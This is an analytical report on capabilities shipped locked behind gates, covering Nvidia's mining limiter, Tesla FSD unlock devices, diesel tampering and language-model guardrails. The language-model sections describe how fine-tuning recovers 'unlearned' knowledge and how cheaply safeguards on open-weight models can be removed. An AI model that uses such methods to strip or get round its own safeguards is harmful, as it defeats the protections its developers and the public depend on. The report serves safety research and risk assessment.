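# Capabilities shipped switched off, and how well the locks on them hold

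## What does it mean to ship a capability switched off?

Many products are delivered with both an ability and something that restricts its use. A car can carry self-driving software that is blocked in its owner's country. A rifle can have an automatic-fire setting that a unit's orders forbid. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can hold knowledge about viruses or software flaws that its developer has trained it not to give out.

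Engineers, soldiers and AI developers use different words for this arrangement, so this report defines three common terms. A *dormant capability* is one that a delivered system already has but that a gate blocks. A *gate* is whatever blocks the capability: a setting, a software lock, a trained refusal, a filter, a licence or an order. A *key holder* is anyone entitled to open or change the gate, usually the maker but sometimes a commander or a customer with special permission.

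### Dormant or absent

From the outside, a capability that is switched off looks the same as one the product lacks. In the early 1990s Intel sold the 486SX, a cheaper version of its 486DX processor without a working maths coprocessor, the part that speeds up calculations with decimals. According to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, Intel removed the coprocessor from the 486SX, but some early versions still had it in a disabled state. The same programs could run at the same speed whether the coprocessor was disabled or missing.

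The difference matters when somebody tries to get the capability back. If it is absent, they have to supply what is missing, such as a component or a program, whereas a dormant capability only requires getting past the gate, which can take very little work. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) describes a Sharp DVD player that could play discs in PAL, the European television format, but only by using a button that Sharp had hidden under the plastic cover of the remote control. Enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover to reach it.

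The question is harder for language models. A model consists of *weights*, the numbers (often billions of them) that its developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, which changes the weights slightly. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights as a file. As the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point explains, anyone with enough computing power can then run, adapt and redistribute the model, and nobody can recall it. A *hosted model* stays on servers that its developer controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore alter the model, limit access to it, take it offline and monitor how people use it. The gates on both kinds of model are called *guardrails*.

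"Unlearning" is a family of training methods meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test of whether these methods delete the knowledge or only hide it. The test is indirect because nobody can look up whether a model's weights contain a given fact.

Their definition of deletion is strict. Suppose a model is made to unlearn whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should look the same afterwards, apart from random variation, whichever year was correct. Formally, deletion means that I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ is the weights after the original training, U is the unlearning process, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

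Deeb and Roger approximated this with an attack. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century, and applied unlearning to all of them. They divided the facts into five groups of 157 questions, fine-tuned the model on four groups, and tested it on the fifth. Since the model could not learn the fifth group's answers from the other four, any improvement there had to come from knowledge still in its weights.

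The attack restored at least 88% of the original accuracy for each of the three unlearning methods tested. This result applies to facts from the model's original training, and to unlearning mild enough to leave the model's other abilities almost intact. Because guessing earns some marks on multiple-choice questions, the share of knowledge recovered is somewhat lower than 88%. Even so, most of the knowledge the methods had supposedly deleted was dormant. The test is less informative when the attack fails, because a better attack might still succeed.

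A cleaner comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the material, which *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses as its standard. Ideally, according to the paper, fine-tuning such a model on harmless data does not bring the material back. Models that have only gone through unlearning tend to recover it.

### Where the gate sits

The location of a gate largely decides who can open it and what stands in an outsider's way.

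| Where the gate sits | Who holds the key | What a bypass has to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| A user setting, such as a menu option or a selector lever | Whoever is entitled to operate the device | Very little: a password, a hidden button or a rule about who may touch the control |
| Signed configuration on the device | The maker, who alone can produce a valid signature | The signature check, or the hardware that performs it |
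| A check on a remote server | The company that runs the server | The server's list of who may do what, or the device's need to ask |
| Refusal trained into a model's weights | The developer, and anyone the developer allows to retrain the model | A learned tendency, by clever wording or by more training |
| A filter around a model | Whoever runs the model | The filter's ability to recognise a dangerous request or answer |
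| A licence, contract or order | The licensor, the government or the commander | No technical obstacle, only the chance of detection and the penalty |

A digital signature is a code that the maker computes from a file and a secret number. The device checks the code before it accepts the file, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character. This makes it very hard for an outsider to write new settings. It gives no protection against a file that the maker signed by mistake, because the device only checks where the file came from.

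How well a remote check works depends on where the capability runs. If it runs on the maker's server, an owner gains nothing by tampering with the device. If it runs on the device, which only asks the server for permission, the owner already has the full capability and needs a way to fake or skip the server's answer. Even then, the maker can look for signs of tampering and withdraw permission later.

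AI developers usually combine two gates. *Refusal training* teaches the model to decline harmful requests, so the refusal is stored in the same weights as the knowledge. A *safety classifier* is a separate model that reads the requests or the answers and blocks or reroutes the dangerous ones. Because the classifier is separate, a developer can adjust it without changing the main model. In 2026, for example, Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, for vetted users.

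That separation helps only while the developer runs the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, points out that a developer who keeps the weights closed can add content filters and controls every point of access. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters, which leaves only the refusal in the weights. The institute describes the safeguards on open-weight models as quick and cheap to remove.

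Licences and orders can restrain people who have something to lose, even though they leave the product unchanged. A company with auditors and a reputation may respect a contract that it could easily break, and a soldier answers to a chain of command. They do little to stop a buyer whom nobody can find or punish.

### How a gate stops holding

The obvious failure is a *bypass*, in which someone who is not a key holder uses the capability anyway. The enthusiasts with Sharp's remote control are a harmless example. Most people who ask whether a lock is secure have a bypass in mind, and the natural remedy is a stronger lock.

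A key holder can also open the gate, deliberately or by mistake. Both cases count as an *authorised unlock*. Controlling who gets a key and recording when they use it help here, but better cryptography doesn't, because the person already has the key.

The third possibility is a *quiet change*, in which the maker alters the gate without clearly telling users or regulators. Makers can now do this long after the sale through an *over-the-air update*, which sends new software or settings to a device remotely. A quiet change can tighten or loosen the gate, and in either case the results of earlier tests may no longer apply to the updated product.

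Two measures let us compare such different cases. The *removal cost* is the money, time and skill needed to defeat a gate while keeping the capability usable. The capability has to stay usable because anyone can stop a language model from refusing by scrambling its weights, but the scrambled model no longer gives sensible answers either. The removal cost also depends on who is defeating the gate. The first person may need months and rare expertise, but if the result is a program or a file, everyone after them only needs to download it.

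The other measure is the *share of units affected*, the proportion of cars, weapons, cards or copies of a model on which the gate has stopped holding. A method may work on almost every unit while only a few owners use it, so the number of units exposed, which shows how bad things could get, can be far larger than the number actually opened. Bypasses tend to spread owner by owner, while authorised unlocks and quiet changes can reach a whole fleet, or every user of a hosted model, in a day.

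### Why makers ship what they then lock

Building one version of a product is often cheaper than building two. Sharp could make a single DVD player for all its buyers, whether or not they wanted to play European discs. McAfee notes that the plastic cover let Sharp keep those economies of scale while selling two sets of features. This doesn't explain why a company would hide a feature that costs it nothing to include.

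Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996) gave the standard answer, which is that manufacturers may damage part of their own output to charge different customers different prices. The best-known example is a laser printer that IBM introduced in 1990. The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) recounts that the cheaper model printed at half the speed, and that PC Magazine discovered it was the same printer with a few extra chips, added at IBM's expense to slow it down. The economist Hahn lists the printer alongside the 486SX, and adds that the damaged version of a product can cost as much to produce as the original, or more.

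McAfee later worked out when this pays. Let v be the most a customer would pay for the full product, λ(v) the most the same customer would pay for the damaged one, and c the cost of making either. At the price a monopolist would charge for the full product alone, selling both versions raises profit if the ratio

(λ(v) − c) / (v − c)

is falling as v rises. In words, the keenest customers have to lose proportionally more from the missing feature than everyone else does.

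Suppose a player costs $50 to make. Ten frequent travellers would pay $200 for the full version and $110 for a locked version that cannot play foreign discs. Ten people who never travel would pay $100 for the full version and $95 for the locked one. If the maker sells only the full version, its best price is $200, and it makes a profit of $1,500 from the ten travellers. If it adds the locked version at $95, it must lower the full version to $185 to keep the travellers from switching. Its profit is then $1,350 from the travellers and $450 from the others, or $1,800 in all. The travellers pay less than before, and ten more people own a player. The surprising part of the 1996 result is that locking a feature can leave the seller and some buyers better off and nobody worse off.

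Adding a lock does not always raise profit. If the lock cut the value by a fifth for every customer, the travellers would find the cheap version too attractive, and the same maker would earn only $1,000 by selling both. McAfee proves that a lock that removes the same proportion of value for every customer is never worth adding when both versions cost the same to make.

A gate of this kind protects revenue, so it can be weak. If a few enthusiasts cut holes in their remote controls, Sharp loses a few sales of the more expensive player, but the scheme still works as long as most customers don't bother. A gate that protects safety has to meet a higher standard, because a bypass may harm people who had no part in the sale. A 1% bypass rate matters little to a printer company, but it could be far too high for a gate that keeps untested driving software off the road or stops a chatbot from giving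 out weapon recipes.

The maker's incentives also differ. A company loses money when a revenue gate fails, so it has reason to watch that gate closely. With a safety gate, customers may be asking, and offering to pay, for what the gate withholds. Some gates serve both purposes, and the maker might maintain such a gate for one purpose but not for the other alone.

Makers also ship locked capabilities for legal reasons. A maker may install a function before regulators have approved it so that it can switch the function on later without a recall. Tesla's driver-assistance software is an example. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* describes how software locks block it by region and how the company can revoke it remotely. Export rules can have a similar effect. When the law forbids selling the full product abroad, the maker can leave a component out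 or turn it off. If the component is only turned off, the foreign buyer owns a dormant capability.

Language models differ from all of these because often nobody decided to build the capability. A developer trains a model on a large, varied body of text, and the model learns knowledge that can do harm along with everything else. The same understanding of biology helps a student, a drug company and a person who wants to make a weapon. Anthropic reports that it never explicitly trained its models to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies, but that its strongest models still outperformed sophisticated models built for protein work.

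Leaving dangerous material out of the training data would keep a model from acquiring the capability, but Deeb and Roger (2024) considered this impractical because the data is so large. Developers therefore lock capabilities they cannot easily remove, sometimes without being sure that the model has them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

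### Nvidia's mining limiter

A lock that the chip company Nvidia put on its graphics cards went through an authorised unlock, a bypass and a quiet change in under twenty months. Graphics cards draw the images in computer games, but they are also good at the repetitive arithmetic of cryptocurrency mining, in which miners earn new coins by using computers to make enormous numbers of guesses at a puzzle. The hash rate is the speed of guessing, usually measured for these cards in millions of guesses per second (MH/s). By early 2021, miners were buying so many cards that gamers could not get them.

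On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the RTX 3060, a graphics card due on 25 February, would come with a driver (the software through which a computer controls the card) that detected the mining of Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, and cut the hash rate, or mining speed, by around 50%. The same post introduced a separate line of processors for professional miners. Nvidia presented the limiter as a way to get cards to gamers, and it may well have been one, but it also split one market into two, as Deneckere and McAfee describe. The limiter belongs with the gates that protect revenue, because a graphics card mining at full speed puts nobody in danger.

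The limiter relied on signed software. Nvidia said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in firmware would stop users from removing it. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* repeats that statement and reports that the card's hash rate dropped from 40–45 MH/s to 20–25 MH/s once it detected mining.

Nvidia itself then released a driver, version 470.05, without the complete limiter. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported on 16 March 2021, less than three weeks after the launch, that the company had given it to developers and Windows testers. Nvidia confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". The signature check worked as intended, and the card accepted the driver because it was a genuine Nvidia product. Nvidia withdrew the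 file, but the driver had no expiry date and copies were already in circulation.

Two things limited the damage: the driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners mostly use Linux, and some of Nvidia's other checks for mining still worked. Still, an unlocked card could bring a small miner about $5 a day. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that Nvidia later reinstated the limiter with driver 466.27. In May 2021, Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* announced that Nvidia was extending the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and would label their boxes "Lite Hash Rate". Cards people had already bought kept their full speed.

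Outsiders needed more than a year to match what Nvidia had done by accident. Partial workarounds came first. One mining program recovered up to 70% of full performance, and another used the remaining 30% to mine a second currency at the same time. One supposed unlocker turned out to be malware, and an estimate of what it takes to remove a lock should include that risk as well as the money spent. NiceHash, a mining software company, announced a full bypass on 7 May 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022).

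Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reported that in its own test on an RTX 3080 Ti, the software raised the hash rate from 77 MH/s to between 108 and 110. (The card started at about 70% of its full rate rather than half, most likely because mining software had already recovered part of the loss.) NiceHash said the method worked on almost every card of that generation. The main exceptions were the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte version of the RTX 3080, which had a newer limiter. The newer limiter lasted another twelve days. On 19 May, TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported that NiceHash had restored 90% of those cards' performance too.

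Removing the limiter took the first party to succeed more than fourteen months of specialist work, and everybody after that needed only a download. Nearly all the limited cards could then be unlocked. That doesn't show how many owners did so, and by then they had less reason to. Tom's Hardware put the profit from an RTX 3080 Ti at about $3.50 a day, at which rate the card would take nearly a year to pay for itself. A lock that holds for a year can be good enough if the capability behind it loses its value in the meantime, although Nvidia's limiter probably did little for gamers even while it held. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) attributes the return of affordable cards to the crash in cryptocurrency prices and a change in Ethereum.

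That change came on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using graphics cards. About a month later, Nvidia released driver 522.25 without the limiter. TechPowerUp relayed one owner's claim that the hash rate had doubled. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) measured a smaller rise on an RTX 3080 Ti, from 75 MH/s to just over 103, and found that mining was unprofitable even at the higher rate. Nvidia did not mention the removal in the release notes, and the news got out because a card owner posted a benchmark result on Reddit.

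## How often do car owners unlock driver assistance that is locked?

Tesla's regional lock keeps its driver-assistance software off roads where no authority has approved it. Bypassing this lock could endanger people, whereas bypassing Nvidia's limiter did not. In 2026, a market developed for small plug-in devices that bypass Tesla's lock.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes, changes lanes and follows a route through city streets. Despite the name, the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla builds the same computer into every car, whether or not local authorities have approved the feature, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*.

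### Why owners wanted the lock open

In South Korea, whether a Tesla's FSD is locked depends mainly on where the car was built, not on what it can do. Under a free trade agreement, the country accepts American-built cars that meet US safety rules without certifying them itself. FSD therefore launched there on the American-built Model S, Model X and Cybertruck, while the Chinese-built Model 3 and Model Y stayed locked. Kenney (2026), in *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode*, notes that some of the locked cars have newer hardware than the permitted ones.

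In April 2026, only 4,292 of Korea's 180,684 registered Teslas could legally use FSD, according to figures from a member of parliament reported in The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded*. Kim Pil-su, a professor of automotive engineering, told the paper that an American-built Tesla costs roughly 20 million won (about $14,000) more than a Chinese-built one, and that FSD adds another 8 to 9 million won. Kim thinks some drivers tried to activate FSD illegally to avoid both costs.

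The Asia Business Daily's *"Government Regulation Is the Issue"...Tesla Denies Responsibility* describes a lawsuit by Korean owners seeking refunds for an FSD option they had paid for but been unable to use for nine years. Tesla replied that regulation was the only obstacle and that it had never said when the feature would arrive. European buyers had a similar grievance, since Tesla had repeatedly postponed its expected approval date there.

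### What the lock relied on

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that exchange messages over an internal network called the CAN bus. Engineers designed it in the 1980s to be cheap and reliable, and in its basic form it doesn't let a computer verify where a message came from. According to Carscoops, the devices plug into this network and make the car register that it is somewhere FSD is allowed.

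If that description is right, the lock could have failed even if Tesla's digital signatures worked perfectly, because the software was genuine and only the information it received was false. But the Korean police have not explained how the devices they seized work. Schock (2026) points out in *Schwarzfahrer 🚗 Tesla-Fahrer knacken Full-Self-Driving-Sperre* that the link to the CAN bus in those cases is an inference from a police photograph.

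A ready-made device cost around €500, and BASENOR's *Tesla FSD CAN Bus Hack Crackdown* (2026) lists prices up to $2,000. Owners could build their own for much less. *South Korea Is Cracking Down On Tesla Users Using This Dangerous Mod* (Loynds, 2026) puts the hardware at $20 and says the code is free online.

Getting past Tesla's locks once took laboratory work. In August 2023, three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin and an independent researcher, Oleg Drokin, showed at the Black Hat security conference that they could run their own software on Tesla's infotainment computer. They disturbed the power supply of a security chip to bypass the check that should have blocked that software, and could then switch on features that owners normally pay for, such as heated rear seats. An update could not fix the weakness because it was in the chip. That December, the three students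 used the same kind of attack, with about €600 of equipment, to get into the computer that runs Tesla's driver assistance.

The Berlin team's equipment cost roughly as much as a ready-made device did in 2026. The ready-made device required less skill, because a buyer only had to plug it in, while the Berlin team had to work on the circuit board itself.

### Tesla's remote shutdowns

In early April 2026, owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey reported that Tesla had remotely woken their cars, found the devices and removed FSD. The cars went back to basic Autopilot, Tesla's simpler assistance system. According to Electrek, Tesla had been searching vehicle logs for abnormal behaviour. Tesla also wrote to owners, warning that they were fully liable for any accident while using a device and that it could refuse warranty repairs even if the device had not caused the damage.

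The penalty for unlocking FSD varied. Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* (2026) quotes a notice telling owners that "some features may be enabled again" after an upcoming software update. In China, notices in the car told owners, including people who had bought FSD, that they had lost it permanently. According to BASENOR, which sells Tesla accessories, owners whom Tesla had caught were no longer receiving FSD updates by late June.

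Tesla may since have eased its enforcement of the lock. BASENOR's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026) reported on 28 August that some banned owners were getting the feature back. The report rests on a single post on X from Whole Mars Catalog, an account that promotes FSD, and Tesla had made no statement. If the post is accurate, the reactivation could have been an amnesty, a new policy or an error, and nobody outside the company knows how many cars it covered.

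### The Korean cases

The best numbers come from South Korea, where the authorities had recorded 85 attempts to unlock Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) by 28 April 2026. The transport ministry had warned owners on 31 March that unlocking it was a crime. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Korea and Government Warn Against Illegal FSD Activation* (2026), Tesla's Korean subsidiary had found a software vulnerability behind the unlocking and reported it to the government as a cybersecurity threat.

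The 85 recorded attempts equal about 0.05% of the 176,392 Teslas that were not allowed to use FSD, or about one in 2,000. The true rate of unlocking could be lower or higher, because some of the 85 attempts may have failed and owners who left no trace are not counted. Privacy law also limits the authorities' access to data from individual vehicles, which makes violations hard to find.

The ministry asked the police to investigate. On 27 October the Seoul Metropolitan Police announced that they had referred 80 owners to prosecutors and seized 21 devices, according to IT之家's *80名特斯拉韩国车主因非法破解激活FSD而被移送检方，查扣21台设备* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Korean news agency Yonhap. Some owners had bought devices from Europe or China. Others, including IT workers, had built their own from open-source code. The law allows up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won.

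The police referred the 80 owners without arresting them, as Schock reports, drawing on Electrek and the Korea JoongAng Daily. The Yonhap account also mentions only the referral. Several English-language outlets, including Kenney's, wrote that the owners had been arrested, probably because of a translation problem. Edaily's *테슬라 'FSD', 인증 없이 켰다…80명 무더기 '적발'* (2026) uses the word *geomgeo*, which dictionaries often translate as "arrest" but which Korean police also use for suspects they have identified but never detained.

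The police knew of no accidents caused by the unlocking, but this is weak evidence of safety. American police record roughly one crash for every 500,000 miles driven. At that rate, 80 cars would each have to drive more than 6,000 miles to have one crash among them on average, and nobody has published how far these cars drove with FSD on.

Meanwhile, Tesla itself legally unlocked FSD for far more cars than outsiders were recorded trying to unlock. *Tesla FSD V14 Lite Launched in Korea… Is My Car Eligible?* (Bizhankook) reports that the company extended a version of FSD to American-built Model 3 and Model Y cars in Korea. *Tesla Allegedly Misled Thousands Of South Korean Customers About 'Full Self-Driving'* (Kalmowitz, 2026) reports that about 20% of Korean Teslas could legally use the feature by November. If the fleet was the same size as in April, the rise from 2.4% amounts to more than 30,000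 cars, compared with 85 recorded attempts by outsiders.

### The figure of 100,000 cars in China

A far larger number circulates for China. Teslarati's account of the crackdown said that over 100,000 owners there had "reportedly" installed the devices, and in November Loynds wrote that "it's estimated" that 100,000 had done so. Neither says who made the estimate or how the owners could have been counted. Electrek's detailed account from April covers the Chinese bans but gives no total. The number can't be traced further back than Teslarati's account, and it deserves little trust because it has no named source.

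Tesla had sold roughly 2.9 million cars in China by the end of 2025, and few of those are old enough to have been scrapped. If 100,000 owners had unlocked FSD, the bypass rate would be about 3.4%.

If the devices worked only on newer cars, of which Tesla sold about 1.3 million in China in 2024 and 2025, the rate would be just under 8%. This is a high bound and probably an overestimate, because some sellers claimed that their devices also worked on older hardware. For a low bound, if Chinese owners unlocked their cars at the 0.05% rate that the authorities recorded in Korea, about 1,400 cars in China would have been unlocked.

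The two bounds differ by a factor of about 160, mostly because people outside Tesla know so little. The lower part of the range seems more likely. At €500 each, 100,000 devices would be a €50 million business. According to a post dated 9 April that Teslarati reproduces, the devices spread widely in the previous month. To reach 100,000 within a month, Chinese owners would have had to install more than 3,000 a day. The trade may have started earlier in China, and home-made devices are cheap, so the figure isn't impossible. But nobody should cite it in a safety argument as a measurement.

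Tesla could settle the question. It detected the devices in its own logs, so it must know at least how many it found.

### Devices that fake attention

A second safeguard, which applies even where FSD is legal, checks that the driver is supervising the system as required. If the car detects no signs of attention, it issues warnings, which owners call "nags". A device that imitates those signs lets the car keep driving while nobody watches the road. The dormant capability is unsupervised driving, which the car can do imperfectly but its maker has not shown to be safe.

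In June 2018, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sent a cease-and-desist letter to the company behind one such product, the Autopilot Buddy. The device was a weight that attached magnetically to a Tesla's steering wheel and made the car register a hand that wasn't there. Its seller advertised it as a way to reduce nagging. The letter gave the company until the end of that month to certify that it had stopped marketing and selling the device in the United States.

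The letter targeted a seller, not existing buyers, and did not end the practice. Electrek reports that Omar Qazi, who runs the Whole Mars Catalog account, evidently used an attention-defeat device while filming FSD drives, and that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, regularly shared the videos. Electrek considers these devices arguably more dangerous than the regional unlockers, with good reason. A driver in Seoul with an illegal copy of FSD may still be watching the road and can correct its mistakes, but a driver who silences the warnings removes the check that anyone is watching. Tesla has also loosened its driver monitoring itself, which is an authorised unlock rather than a bypass.

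There is no public count of devices that defeat driver-attention checks. Even Tesla may not have a good count, because a weight on a steering wheel leaves less evidence for a carmaker to find than an extra computer on the car's network does.

### Diesel pickups

The best example of a measured rate of vehicle tampering comes from diesel pickup trucks rather than self-driving. Modern diesel pickups have filters and catalysts that clean the exhaust, and engine software that limits the truck if they stop working. Some owners remove the hardware and reprogram the engine computer so that the truck runs without it, to get more power, better fuel economy or lower repair bills. This is illegal in the United States.

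In *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated how many diesel pickups had been modified with tampering products. Its enforcement staff based the estimate on evidence they had gathered in civil investigations of companies that made or sold those products. They used this method because few people would admit to a violation in a survey, and inspecting a random sample of trucks would have been expensive.

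The estimate was more than 550,000 trucks in about a decade, or roughly 15% of the diesel pickups originally sold with these controls. The method misses products from companies the EPA had not investigated, so the true number may be higher. Its accuracy also depends on how closely sales match the number of modified trucks, since an owner may buy two products or never install one. Even so, the estimate is much more reliable than anything available for Tesla, because it is based on business records.

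| Case | Vehicles unlocked or modified | Share of the locked fleet | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD in South Korea, to 28 April 2026 | 85 recorded attempts | 0.05% | Cases known to the authorities |
| FSD in China, spring 2026 | 100,000 claimed | 3.4% (range 0.05% to 8%) | Press reports with no named source |
| Diesel pickups in the US, about a decade to 2020 | More than 550,000 | About 15% | Evidence from EPA investigations of sellers |

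The diesel figure of 550,000 trucks over ten years averages about 150 a day, in a mature market with established dealers. For the Chinese claim to be true, a new product would have to have spread more than twenty times as fast for a month, or nearly four times as fast for half a year.

The EPA calculated that the 550,000 modified trucks would emit more than 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes, about a ton each, and 5,000 extra tons of soot and other particles. It compared the effect on air quality to adding more than nine million unmodified diesel pickups to the road. The modified trucks were 15% of a fleet of about 3.7 million, so that is more than twice the size of the whole fleet.

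The trucks show that a small minority of owners can undo most of what a safeguard achieves for everyone else, although the harm from an unlocked car doesn't multiply in the same way.

### Does remote detection make these bypasses temporary?

A defender of software locks could argue that the diesel comparison is unfair because the EPA cannot inspect pickups remotely, so a modified truck stays modified until somebody examines it. Tesla can find a device and switch FSD off within days. On this view, a few owners will always manage to unlock FSD, but they will soon lose it again.

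The Korean evidence partly supports this. On 23 April the transport ministry said that attempts to activate FSD without authorization had fallen sharply that month because Tesla was deactivating it remotely, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request*. Tesla was acting under Korea's vehicle cybersecurity rules, under which makers are expected to respond to attacks, as they are under the UN regulations on vehicle software. A comparable fall in diesel tampering within three weeks seems very unlikely.

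However, according to the same statement, attempts continued on some cars, which was why the ministry called in the police. Industry officials told The Investor that Tesla's blocking updates had limited effect. The reason for the fall in attempts is also unclear. Remote shutdowns may have deterred owners, as may the ministry's warning about prison, which came at almost the same time. The count also depends on detection, so it may have fallen partly because some owners learned to hide their attempts. The police found that suspects had swapped advice on how to keep the car from recording the activation, and sellers of the devices said that unplugging one restored the car's original settings.

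Detection also depends on whether the maker wants to look for unlocked cars. Tesla had strong reasons to look in April 2026, when it was waiting for a Dutch approval of FSD that would open the rest of Europe. A crash in an illegally unlocked car could have damaged its case. The Netherlands approved FSD that month, and Lithuania and Estonia followed in May. If the August report is right, Tesla then softened some of its bans, which would give an owner considering a device reason to think the punishment might not last.

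Even if Tesla finds every unlocked car and switches FSD off, other people on the road are at risk until it does. If Tesla took thirty days to catch each unlocked car in China, and each drove 30 kilometres a day with FSD on, 1,400 cars would cover about 1.3 million kilometres of unapproved driving, and 100,000 cars would cover 90 million.

Because makers can detect bypasses remotely, an owner who uses a €500 device risks losing the warranty and a feature worth thousands. That risk should keep the bypass rate well below the rate diesel tampering reached. Remote detection works best against careless owners whose cars stay in contact with the maker. It is much less effective against the few who hide their traces, and because they are also missing from the counts, nobody knows how many there are.

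## How often do makers and permitted users turn a safeguard off?

The Korean and Chinese owners who plugged devices into their Teslas had no right to open the lock. Many more drivers turn off a safeguard with the maker's permission, such as the system that keeps a car in its lane, and researchers have counted these drivers fairly well. Makers also change safeguards themselves, but nobody keeps a similar count of those changes. The evidence is a handful of cases, most of which became public because an outsider happened to notice.

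### Tesla's changes to its own safeguards

The attention warnings in Tesla's Autopilot include prompts to apply a little force to the steering wheel. In June 2023, a hacker known as greentheonly found a hidden setting in Tesla's software that turned these prompts off. He called it "Elon Mode", according to Drive Tesla Canada's *NHTSA raises concerns over hands-free version of Autopilot*. Around the start of that year, Elon Musk had agreed with a Twitter user that drivers with more than 10,000 miles of FSD experience shouldn't have to see the prompts, and said an update was coming, according to Bishop's *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (2023).

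On 26 July 2023, NHTSA (2023) wrote to Tesla about an Autopilot configuration that let people drive "for extended periods" without a prompt. NHTSA did not mention the hacker or the nickname in the letter, so the link to Elon Mode is likely but unconfirmed. The agency was concerned that more drivers might try to activate the setting now that the public knew about it. It ordered Tesla to state under oath how many customers' cars had the setting, how many had it enabled, why Tesla had put it there, and whether any of those cars had crashed. Tesla faced penalties of up to $26,315 a day if it failed to answer. NHTSA made the order public on 29 August by posting the letter online, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla ordered by regulators to address new issue over Autopilot* (2023).

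Neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published the counts. Drive Tesla Canada knew of no public software version that let an ordinary owner turn the prompts off, which suggests that few customers used the setting. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all its cars on US roads, to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The recall resulted from an investigation NHTSA opened in 2021, so the hidden setting was at most one reason for it.

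Tesla openly offered an earlier change in a settings menu. On 20 October 2020, it sent customers who were testing FSD an update that let the car roll through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver must halt, at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) that the car would do this only if the driver had enabled the "rolling stop" option, visibility was good, every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, and the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

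Tesla and NHTSA met about the rolling-stop function on 10 and 19 January 2022, and Tesla decided to recall it on 20 January. The function had been available for 15 months, and the software was on 53,822 cars. Tesla did not report how many drivers had enabled it and knew of no crashes. Musk wrote that "there were no safety issues", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022), but Tesla conceded in its filing that the function might increase the risk of a collision. On its recall page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla said it had carried out the recall "proactively", although it made the decision the day after its second meeting with NHTSA.

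In late 2025, Tesla also relaxed its monitoring of phone use. Musk told shareholders in November that the car was "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road" and that Tesla would soon allow texting, after checking the safety statistics. Less than a month later, an owner noticed that the car no longer responded to long looks at a phone. Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, reported that when asked on X whether drivers could now text, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". InsideEVs, in *Tesla Full Self-Driving, Now With More Texting And Driving*, could not establish what Musk meant by the traffic condition. Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state, and the Model Y manual still told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features.

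Owners learned of the change from a reply on social media, while the manual told them the opposite. Alexandra Mueller, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, told Rogelberg that safety assessments of such a system stop applying once it no longer keeps the driver involved.

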